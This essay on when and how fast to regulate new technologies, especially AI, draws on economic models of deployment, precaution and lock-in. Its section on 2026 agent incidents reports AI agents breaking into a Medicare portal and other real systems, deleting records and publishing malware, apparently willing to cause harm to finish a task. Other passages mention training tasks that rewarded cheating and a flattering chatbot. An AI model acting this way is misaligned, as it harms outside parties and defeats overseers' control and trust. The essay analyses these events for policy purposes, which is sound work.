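One cause of entrenchment is money already spent. Imagine an owner who can build an ordinary factory for $100 million or a cleaner one for $110 million. Before construction, a rule requiring the cleaner design costs the owner $10 million. If the ordinary factory is already running and can't be converted, the same rule costs the owner $110 million for a replacement. If clean air is worth $50 million to the neighbours, the rule is worth having before construction but not after, even though the smoke does them the same harm. The owner also has more reason to fight the rule after construction, because it costs eleven times as much.

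Users also come to depend on a technology, and a company can turn that dependence into political support. When the mayor of New York proposed a cap on ride-hailing cars in 2015, Uber added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits it said the cap would cause and invited them to email the city. The city dropped the plan. The city council froze new licences in 2018, but by then the number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000.

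Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, describes this as a race in *Regulating AI* (2025). He assumes that people learn about a new technology's harms mostly by using it, so a well-meaning policymaker has to let the industry grow to find out what to regulate. But the industry gains political power as it grows, and by the time the policymaker knows the right rule, the industry may be able to block it. Collingridge thought late control was hard mainly because other technologies had grown up around the first one. In Callander's account, the industry's political power would make late control hard even if engineers could change the technology quickly.

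According to Callander, an industry's political power depends on how many votes the industry and its suppliers can deliver, how much the public sympathizes with them, how much money they have, and whether their voters live in places that decide elections. Power is therefore not simply proportional to size, and a rich company with few employees and a bad reputation may be weaker than it looks. As a warning, Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, whose largest firms used their high market values to make it the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

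The first companies in a market also gain political influence first, and can use it against competitors as well as regulators. If a rival develops a better approach, the incumbents can lobby for technical standards that favour their own. Rivals who expect this have a reason to copy the established approach rather than explore alternatives. Callander considers this kind of lock-in pure waste.

The chapter supports its argument with examples, but it doesn't measure how fast policymakers learn or industries gain power. The outcome depends on which happens faster, and quicker deployment speeds up both. The cryptocurrency example shows how much an industry spent, but not that the money stopped a rule officials had learned was necessary. New York's experience suggests that a city can lose to a new lobby and still win three years later, though with greater losses.

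Callander suggests two ways to help the policymaker. A legislature could give a specific agency authority over AI before the industry is strong enough to influence the choice, though the industry might later capture the agency. Or the legislature could keep the sources of political power in separate companies, so that the firms with the most money don't also have the most workers and the most popular products.

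### When workers lose jobs faster than they can retrain

Levy Yeyati compares the same amount of automation arriving at two speeds. In his model, 35% of work is eventually automated, and a tenth of that is already automated at the start. Each displaced worker joins a queue for retraining. Without crowding, a worker would get through in about nine and a half months on average. But the system can place at most 2.6% of the workforce in new jobs each year, so a longer queue lowers everyone's chance of finishing soon. Workers in the queue can also leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability insurance.

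With the 14.6-year adoption curve used earlier, displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce a year, the most the system can handle. With the faster, 4.4-year curve, it peaks at 8.75%. The queue grows, and the people who get through it enter their new occupations together, which pushes down wages there and makes waiting even less attractive. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8.0% to 26.0%. As a share of the whole workforce, this is an increase from about one person in 40 to one in 12.

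These results come from a model, and nobody has observed the 26%. The 8% is an input, which Levy Yeyati took from a 2024 survey of displaced American workers and set the model to reproduce. The survey recorded people's situation at one moment, so it can't show whether those who had left work stayed out.

The most important unknown is how many workers the system can absorb. Levy Yeyati did not measure this capacity and presents it as a scenario. If it is halved, the share who leave rises from 24.4% to 45.3%. In the United States, 2.6% of the workforce is more than four million people a year, while the main federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. Most people who lose a job find another without such a programme, so real capacity must be far above 37,119, but it could be well above or below four million.

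The model also assumes that each unit of automation displaces a worker. Levy Yeyati cites evidence from France that firms can employ more people on average after adopting AI. If that holds widely, the queue would be shorter at either speed.

Even within the model, faster adoption can be worthwhile because people get the benefits sooner. At the reference capacity, it increases welfare on balance if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least another 7.2%, and market output if the gain is at least 12.0%. The welfare threshold is lower because the welfare measure includes some value for the free time of people who have stopped working. This threshold falls to 3.8% if automation eventually replaces 25% of work instead of 35%, and rises to 9.9% if it replaces 45%. Of the three outside estimates of the productivity gain that Levy Yeyati uses (1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%), only the highest exceeds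 7.2%, and none reaches 12.0%.

Employers have little reason to take the queue into account. A worker who loses a job at the peak of the slower path lengthens everyone else's wait, at a cost of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is only 0.46 years. An employer who pays none of it may automate at the worst time, even when waiting would be better for society.

A similar backlog formed at the AI company Anthropic in 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring the company was producing simulated tasks for training its Claude models faster than it could vet them. Some of the tasks were faulty and rewarded cheating. Human reviewers had to rule on each task that the automatic checks flagged, and they fell behind. In April the company froze all changes for about a month and withdrew more than 10% of the tasks until staff had fixed them.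 Anthropic could clear its backlog because it controlled how fast new tasks arrived, but no one can pause an economy's job losses while training colleges catch up.

### When a chatbot learns from the people it advises

Language models learn from what people write and repeat some of it to other people, whose writing then trains later models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop could lock in a population's beliefs, including false ones.

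Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes imprecise measurements and tells the AI the result, and the AI combines the answers and reports back. People treat its report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier guesses, so they count those guesses twice. The group ends up certain of a wrong answer if

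(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's view and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. The left side measures how strong a belief is when it returns from a trip to the AI and back. Above 1, the echo grows with every round until it drowns out new measurements. At 1 or below, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1. The condition looks even easier to meet with a million users, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to the views of larger groups.

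They then ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. In each round, these characters consulted an "authority" that seemed to be an expert but drew only on the group's own opinions. On all four topics, the characters' opinions converged near one end of the range. However, the characters were told how far to trust the authority and never saw new evidence that could have changed their minds.

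The last part of the study uses a public dataset of about 838,000 chats between ChatGPT and 167,000 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what the users wrote. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also examined the dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, since the new version would have learned from more recent human writing. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates with enough data. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, the results on all six measures were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

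Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. Something else may have changed around the same dates. The study also measures what people typed, which is only loosely related to what they believe. If users ask more often about one election, their conversations become less varied, but they may disagree about the candidates as much as before. So there is much less evidence for this effect than for accumulating harm or entrenchment. If the effect is real, it would be unusually hard to notice, because the people who might have complained would increasingly agree with the system.

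### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Staff had asked it to research medical spending, and it was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved public and non-public files. When the government announced the breach, it had no evidence that the agent had reached personal information.

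Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The break-in happened on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after searching billions of old runs. On 10 September it emailed a public address for reporting security problems. The agency's staff saw the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened, and called it unacceptable.

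Anthropic found that its own models had done similar things during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes intrusions into three organizations' systems, and the company later found a fourth case. In one case, a model copied a real company's user data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and fifteen outside systems ran it in the hour or so before the repository's security system removed it.

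| Incident | When it happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| First three Claude cases | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Claude case | January | August | By September | September |

Anthropic began looking for cases only because OpenAI had announced on 21 July that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Once Anthropic started looking, it found the first three cases in two days and published them within a week. The two victims it reached hadn't noticed anything. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the Hugging Face investigation who said OpenAI took about a week to notice the attack, by which time others had contained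 it. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters had written about it.

Experts warned about leaded petrol early, but governments took decades to act. In this case, nobody defended the intrusions, yet it took a long time to discover them and tell the people affected.

Understanding an incident can also take longer than finding it. In July Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that account. Further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

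Anthropic paused some tests and training, isolated its riskiest test systems more securely, and added monitors that can stop a model mid-action. It also set rules for outside testers and gave METR access for an independent investigation. The models themselves have improved less. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

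OpenAI apologized and said it would set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government ordered a review by the prime minister's department. The resulting report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious hackers but not for a company's software breaking in without anyone intending it.

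Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to explore a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The government also plans an AI safety regulator (The Queenslander, *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach*, 2026) with significant penalties (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). But the review asks the government only to "consider" making companies report incidents by a deadline, and legislation is not due until 2027, so the decision lag continues.

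The review recommends that Australia keep encouraging leading AI companies to set up research and training there, in order to gain leverage over them. This is in tension with Callander's argument. A company with Australian offices has more to lose from an Australian fine, but it also has Australian employees and suppliers, whose votes Callander lists as one source of political power.

The incidents also show a weakness in rules that apply only when a product goes on sale, because outsiders bore the risk before the companies had deployed the systems in the ordinary sense. All four Claude cases happened in Anthropic's pre-release tests, and the Medicare agent was internal.

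### Cheap corrections and the victims of delay

Many early deployments go wrong without causing lasting damage. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days of releasing it, and few people would argue that the company should have spent years preparing the update.

Delaying a technology can lead to more deaths than releasing it with a flaw, and airbags are an example. The US road-safety regulator estimates that front airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. It also attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags. Early models inflated so forcefully that they could kill a child or a small adult in a minor crash. Manufacturers began fitting gentler bags in the late 1990s, after the regulator changed its test. Nearly nine in ten of the deaths attributed to airbags were in cars built before 1998. A better design from the start would have saved most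 of those people, but if regulators had kept airbags out of cars until everyone was sure of the design, many more people would have died in ordinary crashes.

Markets can also change before a rule takes effect. *Regulating Yesterday's Market*, an opinion piece in The Daily Economy, cites the monopoly case that the US government filed against Google in 2020. By the time the judge chose remedies in 2025, people had begun to use chatbots in place of search engines, and he wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case". The article treats this as a reason for caution about regulating fast-moving industries. It is at least as good a reason for faster courts, since a remedy in 2021 would have suited the market at the time.

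### What makes a mistake recoverable

A mistake is easier to recover from if the harm shows up while few people are exposed, which depends on how quickly the technology is adopted as well as how soon the harm appears. When an airbag caused a death, investigators could usually tell soon after the crash. Asbestos took about forty years to cause mesothelioma, so millions of people had breathed the dust before anyone could connect it to the disease.

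Someone also has to be able to undo a release, as OpenAI could with GPT-4o. Car makers could change the airbags in next year's cars but not in the millions already on the road. A company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't take back the copies.

Harm is easier to correct when few people lose money from the correction. Car makers had no reason to prefer airbags that killed children, but the makers of leaded petrol stood to lose sales.

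Fixing the product may not repair the damage. Ozone forms again once the chemicals that destroy it are gone, but a child who has absorbed lead does not regain the lost IQ points. A 60-year-old worker who gave up waiting for retraining is unlikely to return when the queue gets shorter. The damage from the Medicare breach was easy to repair because the portal held statistics. If it had held patients' records, fixing the portal in September would not have made those records private again.

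## Is it better to wait or to learn by deploying?

People rarely know everything a new technology will do before they use it. They can study it longer and go without its benefits in the meantime, or they can start using it and find out, at the risk of getting hurt or becoming unable to give it up. Economists call finding out through use "learning by doing." "Learning by waiting" means finding out as time passes, without using the technology more. People who disagree about delay often make different assumptions about which kind of learning works.

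### Precaution and permissionless innovation

The precautionary principle has many versions. According to *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017), they share the idea that when an activity could be catastrophic for human health or the environment, people should take measures to prevent the catastrophe even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. Governments agreed on a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

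Supporters of precaution point to cases like asbestos, where the proof of harm came from people who were already ill. *Analyzing Precautionary Regulation* (Todt and Luján, 2014) argues that precaution is compatible with scientific method and does not necessarily curtail innovation. The European Environment Agency says that a debate about precaution can lead people to ask what they want from a technology as well as whether it is dangerous. In France, which wrote the precautionary principle into its constitution in 2005, an argument about the risks of genetically modified crops grew into one about the future of farming.

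Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues instead that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to restrict one in advance should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. People can deal with problems if they develop. He argues that a government that plans for every worst case also prevents the best cases, and that people learn from experience, including mistakes. They adapt through new habits, social pressure and technical fixes, and courts can apply existing laws. His examples of needless precaution include taxi commissions that tried to keep out Uber and a 2013 order that stopped 23andMe from marketing health information with its home genetic tests.

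Thierer says this is not an absolutist position. He accepts that some precaution may be necessary if a rigorous cost-benefit analysis supports it, and he mentioned new drugs as a possible case in an interview with Jared Meyer. But in a remark quoted in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he says that a strict precautionary principle would have banned planes, trains and cars, and that these became safer only through constant trial and error. Cars only partly support his point, since American manufacturers had seventy years of trial and error before a federal law made them fit seat belts.

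The two sides disagree less than their slogans imply. Thierer defines the precautionary principle as a demand that developers prove their product will cause no harm, even to cultural norms and traditions. Hardly any product could pass that test, and the Rio Declaration does not require such proof. The two sides still disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a government acts, and who has to supply it. Doctors and the makers of leaded petrol disagreed about the same two questions in 1925.

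One way to decide how much evidence of harm should justify a ban is to compare the losses from banning a safe product and allowing a harmful one. A book from the US National Academies describes this approach, which it takes from Page's 1978 analysis. Suppose a ban would forgo a gain of 10 if the product is safe and prevent a loss of 30 if it is harmful. If p is the probability of harm, the ban is worthwhile when 30p > 10(1 − p), or when p is above 25%. If the possible loss is 1,000, the threshold falls to about 1%. A small probability of harm can therefore justify a ban when the possible loss is many times greater than the gain. But this calculation treats the decision as final, even though the government may know more next year.

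### A worked example

Suppose the same product is available for two periods. Using it for one period gains 10 if it is safe and loses 30 if it is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is 0.2, so the average result for one period of use is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. The table adds the average results for both periods, with equal weight on each.

| Decision in the first period | First period | Second period | Total |
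|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully and irreversibly | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, if time alone reveals the truth | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Wait, if only use reveals the truth | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Deploy fully but reversibly, if use reveals the truth | 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 10 |
| Deploy irreversibly at one-tenth scale, if use reveals the truth | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4 | 7.6 |

People who wait and learn the truth use the product in the second period only if it is safe, so they gain 10 with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise lose nothing. If they wait and learn nothing, they face the original gamble with one period left. Waiting is therefore worth twice as much as permanent deployment if people learn the truth without using the product, and half as much if they can learn it only through use.

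A full deployment that people can reverse does best, because they gain something in the first period and can still stop. It would also do best if people could learn whether the product is safe just by waiting. With an irreversible pilot at a tenth of full scale, they expand to full scale if the product is safe. If it isn't, they keep losing 3 a period because they can't withdraw the pilot.

People may not know whether they can reverse a deployment. Let s be the chance that they can't. A full deployment that reveals whether the product is harmful is then worth 10 − 6s, because the product has a one-in-five chance of being harmful and being stuck with a harmful product means a loss of 30. Deploying is better than waiting, which is worth 8, only if s is less than a third.

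### If time reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a case in which waiting works. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster that damages every sector using it, and some of those sectors can't then switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

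The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that none is coming, and they learn this at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, because misuse of a more capable tool does more harm. A planner who wants the best average result should switch a sector to the new technology when

αN − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (D − α)N / (ρ − g_N)]

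O and N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector, so the left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology will cause a disaster at all, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then strike, and η is the probability that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the cost of being stuck from then on, which is the old technology's lost output plus the damage, DN, minus what the new technology still produces. g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies, and ρ is the planner's discount rate.

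At first the gain is small and μ is high, so only the least dangerous sectors should switch, if any. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the other sectors follow. Adoption is therefore gradual, and it usually accelerates once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20% initial probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before any disaster, and an even chance of getting stuck with the new technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, the old technology grows at 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

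The last term of the formula explains why people should adopt the better technology more slowly. Damage that grows at 2.6% a year forever, discounted at 4%, adds up to 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times the first year's damage. If the damage grows at 3.8%, the multiple is 500. The benefits grow faster too, but a planner who delays gives up only a few years of benefits, while a mistake does damage every year from then on. The summary of the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), says that this holds if social damages are large.

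The result also depends on the damage being permanent. If people could repair it after 20 years, the two multiples would be about 17 and 20, and with the other numbers unchanged, the planner should adopt the faster-growing technology sooner. So the argument for extra caution about powerful technologies is strong for harm like extinction or a permanent loss of democracy, but much weaker for harm that people can eventually undo.

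Firms in the model adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company may even profit from disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. The most dangerous sectors may therefore adopt it first. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that temporarily barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting it, while letting the others choose freely, can be better than no regulation.

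### If only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use may help people learn, but leave this out of their model. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes it the central assumption. A regulator chooses a scale of adoption, x, between 0 and 1 for the first of two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. The regulator discovers a harmful technology in the first period with probability x, so half-scale use gives an even chance of finding out. If nothing bad appears, the probability of harm falls from μ to

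μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ)]

If adoption is reversible, the regulator can deploy fully, learn the truth and stop if necessary. With a weight δ on the second period, the average result is b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b, which is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the formula's denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus. In the worked example, the benefit b is 10 and the damage d is 40, so a harmful product causes a net loss of 30. If both periods count equally, the regulator should deploy when the chance of harm is below 40%. The limit would be 25% if the regulator learned nothing from deployment. At a 30% chance of harm, for instance, the product loses 2 on average in the first period, but the regulator then knows whether to continue, which is worth 7 on average in the second. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*,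 a summary of the research, therefore describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head".

Some caution is justified again when deployment is irreversible. In the worked example, the average result of an irreversible deployment at scale x is 2 + 8x − 6x². The best scale is two-thirds, which yields about 4.7, compared with 4 for full deployment and 2 for waiting.

In Gans's model, a pilot with a tenth of the use has only a tenth of the chance of discovering the harm. The 7.6 in the table assumed that even a small pilot always reveals whether the product is harmful. The first period still yields 0.2. In the second, a safe product adds 0.8 × 10 = 8, a harmful one that the pilot exposed subtracts 0.2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.06, and a harmful one that it missed subtracts 0.2 × 0.9 × 30 = 5.4, because the regulator has by then expanded it to everyone. The total falls from 7.6 to 2.74. A one-tenth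 pilot beats immediate full deployment only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of exposing a harm.

How much a pilot reveals depends on the kind of harm. A trial with 10,000 patients can find a side effect that affects one in a hundred within weeks. But a pilot of a messaging app with a tenth of teenagers may not show what happens once so many use it that those without it are left out socially. A five-year pilot of asbestos would have found no mesothelioma, however many people it included, because the disease takes decades to appear.

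Gans also finds that learning can justify some irreversible use of a technology that is expected to do more harm than good. Suppose the chance of harm is 27%, so that the product loses 0.8 a period on average. Without learning, nobody should use it. A half-scale deployment loses an average of 0.4 in the first period. In the second, weighting each outcome by its probability, a safe product adds 7.3, a harmful one that the regulator discovered subtracts 2.025, and a harmful one that it missed subtracts 4.05. The total over both periods is 0.825, slightly better than not deploying.

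Gans argues that laboratory tests work best for products that behave much the same in the laboratory as in ordinary life, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A short study of AI in schools might find that it makes students harder to assess and less motivated, but miss the value of personal tutoring over several years, and regulators could then delay a useful product. He adds that preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it. For example, if a government can quickly retrain workers who lose their jobs, it has less to gain from rushing to find out whether AI will displace them.

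In both models, people become more confident as long as no harm appears. That confidence is justified only if any harm would have appeared by now and someone independent was looking for it. For decades, nobody independent was looking for harm from leaded petrol. Callander also expects wide use to make a technology harder to reverse by giving its industry political power, an effect that neither model includes. If Callander is right, the full reversible deployment worth 10 may turn into the irreversible one worth 4.

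### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

We learn the effects of many technologies through both use and time. A drug's side effect, for instance, may become visible only after many people have taken it and several years have passed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks. If society's payoff is v, the firm's is g(v), where g is convex, so the firm can gain disproportionately from a good technology or bear only part of the harm from a bad one.

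The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. It therefore looks for the policy with the best worst case,

max (over policies) of min (over the firm's knowledge and preferences) of E[v₁ + βv₂ + β²v₃ + …]

where v₁, v₂ and so on are society's payoffs in successive periods and β is the weight on each later period relative to the one before. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit achieves this. The regulator caps the scale of the technology in each period, with no penalty up to the cap and a prohibitive one above it. To set the cap, it works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge. It then adjusts the cap as use and time produce new information.

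The proof compares firms that know different amounts. If the firm knows only what the regulator knows, no policy can do better than letting the regulator choose the scale, so no policy can beat the speed limit. A firm that knows more may choose to stay below the limit. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any information that leads it to slow down would on balance make slowing down better for society too. The firm's extra knowledge can therefore only improve on the guaranteed result.

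Suppose the regulator in the worked example caps deployment in the first period at one-tenth, and the firm bears only 10 of the loss of 30. Without extra knowledge, the firm would expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 a period from full deployment, so it deploys up to the cap immediately. If its private tests show that the product is harmful, the firm expects a loss and sells nothing, so society avoids the pilot's loss of 3 a period. If the tests show that the product is safe, the cap, which is designed for the worst case, still limits the firm to one-tenth, and society misses a gain of 9 in the first period.

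Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only policy offering the guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. Some schemes that add taxes or payments below the cap look equally good at the start, but the regulator could later improve on them. A firm that expected such a change might time its decisions to influence it.

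The guarantee is only as good as the regulator's judgement. A company that profits from a harmful product would operate at the cap whatever it knew, so society would not benefit from its knowledge. The regulator also must know how much each gain and harm matters to society, and people who agree about the facts may still disagree about that.

Slowing a technology can also give people time to make it safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a bad technology can become good, for instance if engineers find a remedy or legislators adapt the law, provided that this becomes harder as more people use the technology. They leave open where to set the limits, who should decide and how to enforce them.

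They also think, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models was premature, because people have since learned a lot from stronger models without significant harm. That version of the paper is dated 2 June 2026, seventeen days before an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal. The breach did little direct damage, but a judgement that there has been no significant harm so far can quickly become outdated.

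### How often has precaution been a mistake?

A cautious default has serious drawbacks if governments often restrict harmless things. Hansen and Tickner looked for such mistakes in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter that builds on an earlier study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction. Most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation.

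A case counted as a real false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | Claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
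| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most damaging of the four false alarms was the American response to swine flu in 1976. After twelve soldiers fell ill at a base in New Jersey and one died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, 107 cases of the nerve disease had been reported, including six deaths. The swine flu epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials thought it would then take too long to distribute.

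From 1977, the United States required products containing the sweetener saccharin to carry a cancer warning, because saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism behind those cancers did not seem to apply to people. In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest. The disease returned but did far less damage than expected.

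The fourth false alarm was about food irradiation, which kills insects and bacteria. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies found that animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency began to allow irradiation more widely in the 1980s, after reviewing more than 400 toxicity studies.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid justified precaution. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to the original study, Cox (2007) objects that their criteria label many uncertain risks as real. He says they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as a proven cause. They also counted an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that a dioxin risk was real. He argues that a researcher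 using such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, and would find few false alarms however many there were.

Cox's objection applies to the 28 "real" risks, but the 32 unsettled cases matter at least as much. If all 32 proved harmless and governments had regulated every one, false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. Even a correct count would not show how often precaution goes wrong, because critics chose the cases. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

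The definition also leaves out some serious mistakes. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, is listed as an alarm that didn't lead to regulation. Its American manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, although the evidence did not support the claims, and regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. On nuclear power, Hansen and Tickner reasonably point to the cost of reactors and their waste, but they don't weigh these against deaths from coal pollution.

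Of the four confirmed false alarms, only the one over food irradiation clearly kept a technology from people who might have benefited. The swine flu programme did the opposite, since officials rushed a new vaccine to 40 million people as a precaution. The study therefore contains little evidence about the mistake that worries Thierer most, delaying or blocking a useful technology. If a ban stops a company from developing a product, nobody may ever find out that it would have been safe, so it is unlikely to appear on a list of false alarms.

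A modest point against the critics still holds. Most of the examples they found when looking for overreactions were either real risks or too uncertain to support their case, so they have not shown that governments constantly regulate imaginary dangers. But Hansen and Tickner have not established that false alarms are rare.

They also suggest that people can catch over-regulation quickly. This happened with swine flu, because the winter passed without an epidemic. Over-regulation of irradiation took longer to catch, but scientists could test irradiated food by feeding it to animals while the restrictions remained. If only ordinary use could have shown that it was safe, the restrictions would have blocked the evidence needed to lift them.

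### The case for iterative deployment

AI companies often argue that people have to learn about AI by using it. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), writes that society has to contend with, understand and integrate each level of capability before the next, and that this takes time. He adds that OpenAI does not mean iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy.

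The company adopted the approach after initially withholding GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 because it feared misuse. Altman now calls that fear a "misplaced worry". But a good outcome does not prove that caution was a mistake. In the worked example, waiting can be the better choice even though the product is safe four times in five.

According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect a sudden jump from AI that solved toy problems to AI that could change the world. In that case, experience with weak systems would teach people little about the dangerous one, and extreme caution early on would make sense. OpenAI now expects continuous progress, in which each system is a good guide to the next. Deployment then gives people time to adapt and shows the company how users misuse its products. But OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models may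 not hold for future ones.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. When staff began using it, it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then restored limited access. The company concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it also needs limited deployment, close monitoring, and the ability to intervene, pause or go back.

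These conditions are close to the ones where deployment does best in the worked example. OpenAI can meet them for a model that runs on its own servers, such as GPT-4o, but not for one that anyone can download. OpenAI says it might limit a future model to trusted users, or release only the tools the model has developed, if the model's risks outweigh its benefits.

Monitoring also has to be quick. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach when it happened, and the agent responsible was internal. Restricting a system to a company's own staff therefore does not protect outsiders if the system can reach their computers. For iterative deployment to work, the company has to limit what the system can do as well as who can use it.

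A company also has to slow down when the evidence warrants it, even if a competitor does not. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that an unregulated market is unlikely to handle the risks of AI in the way that is best for society. Under iterative deployment, the company sets its own pace, and Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis suggests that it will move too fast if others bear much of the harm. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further, but does not say what would trigger one.

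The approach also works only if harm becomes apparent before the next release, as the flattery in GPT-4o did. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could take several releases to recognize.

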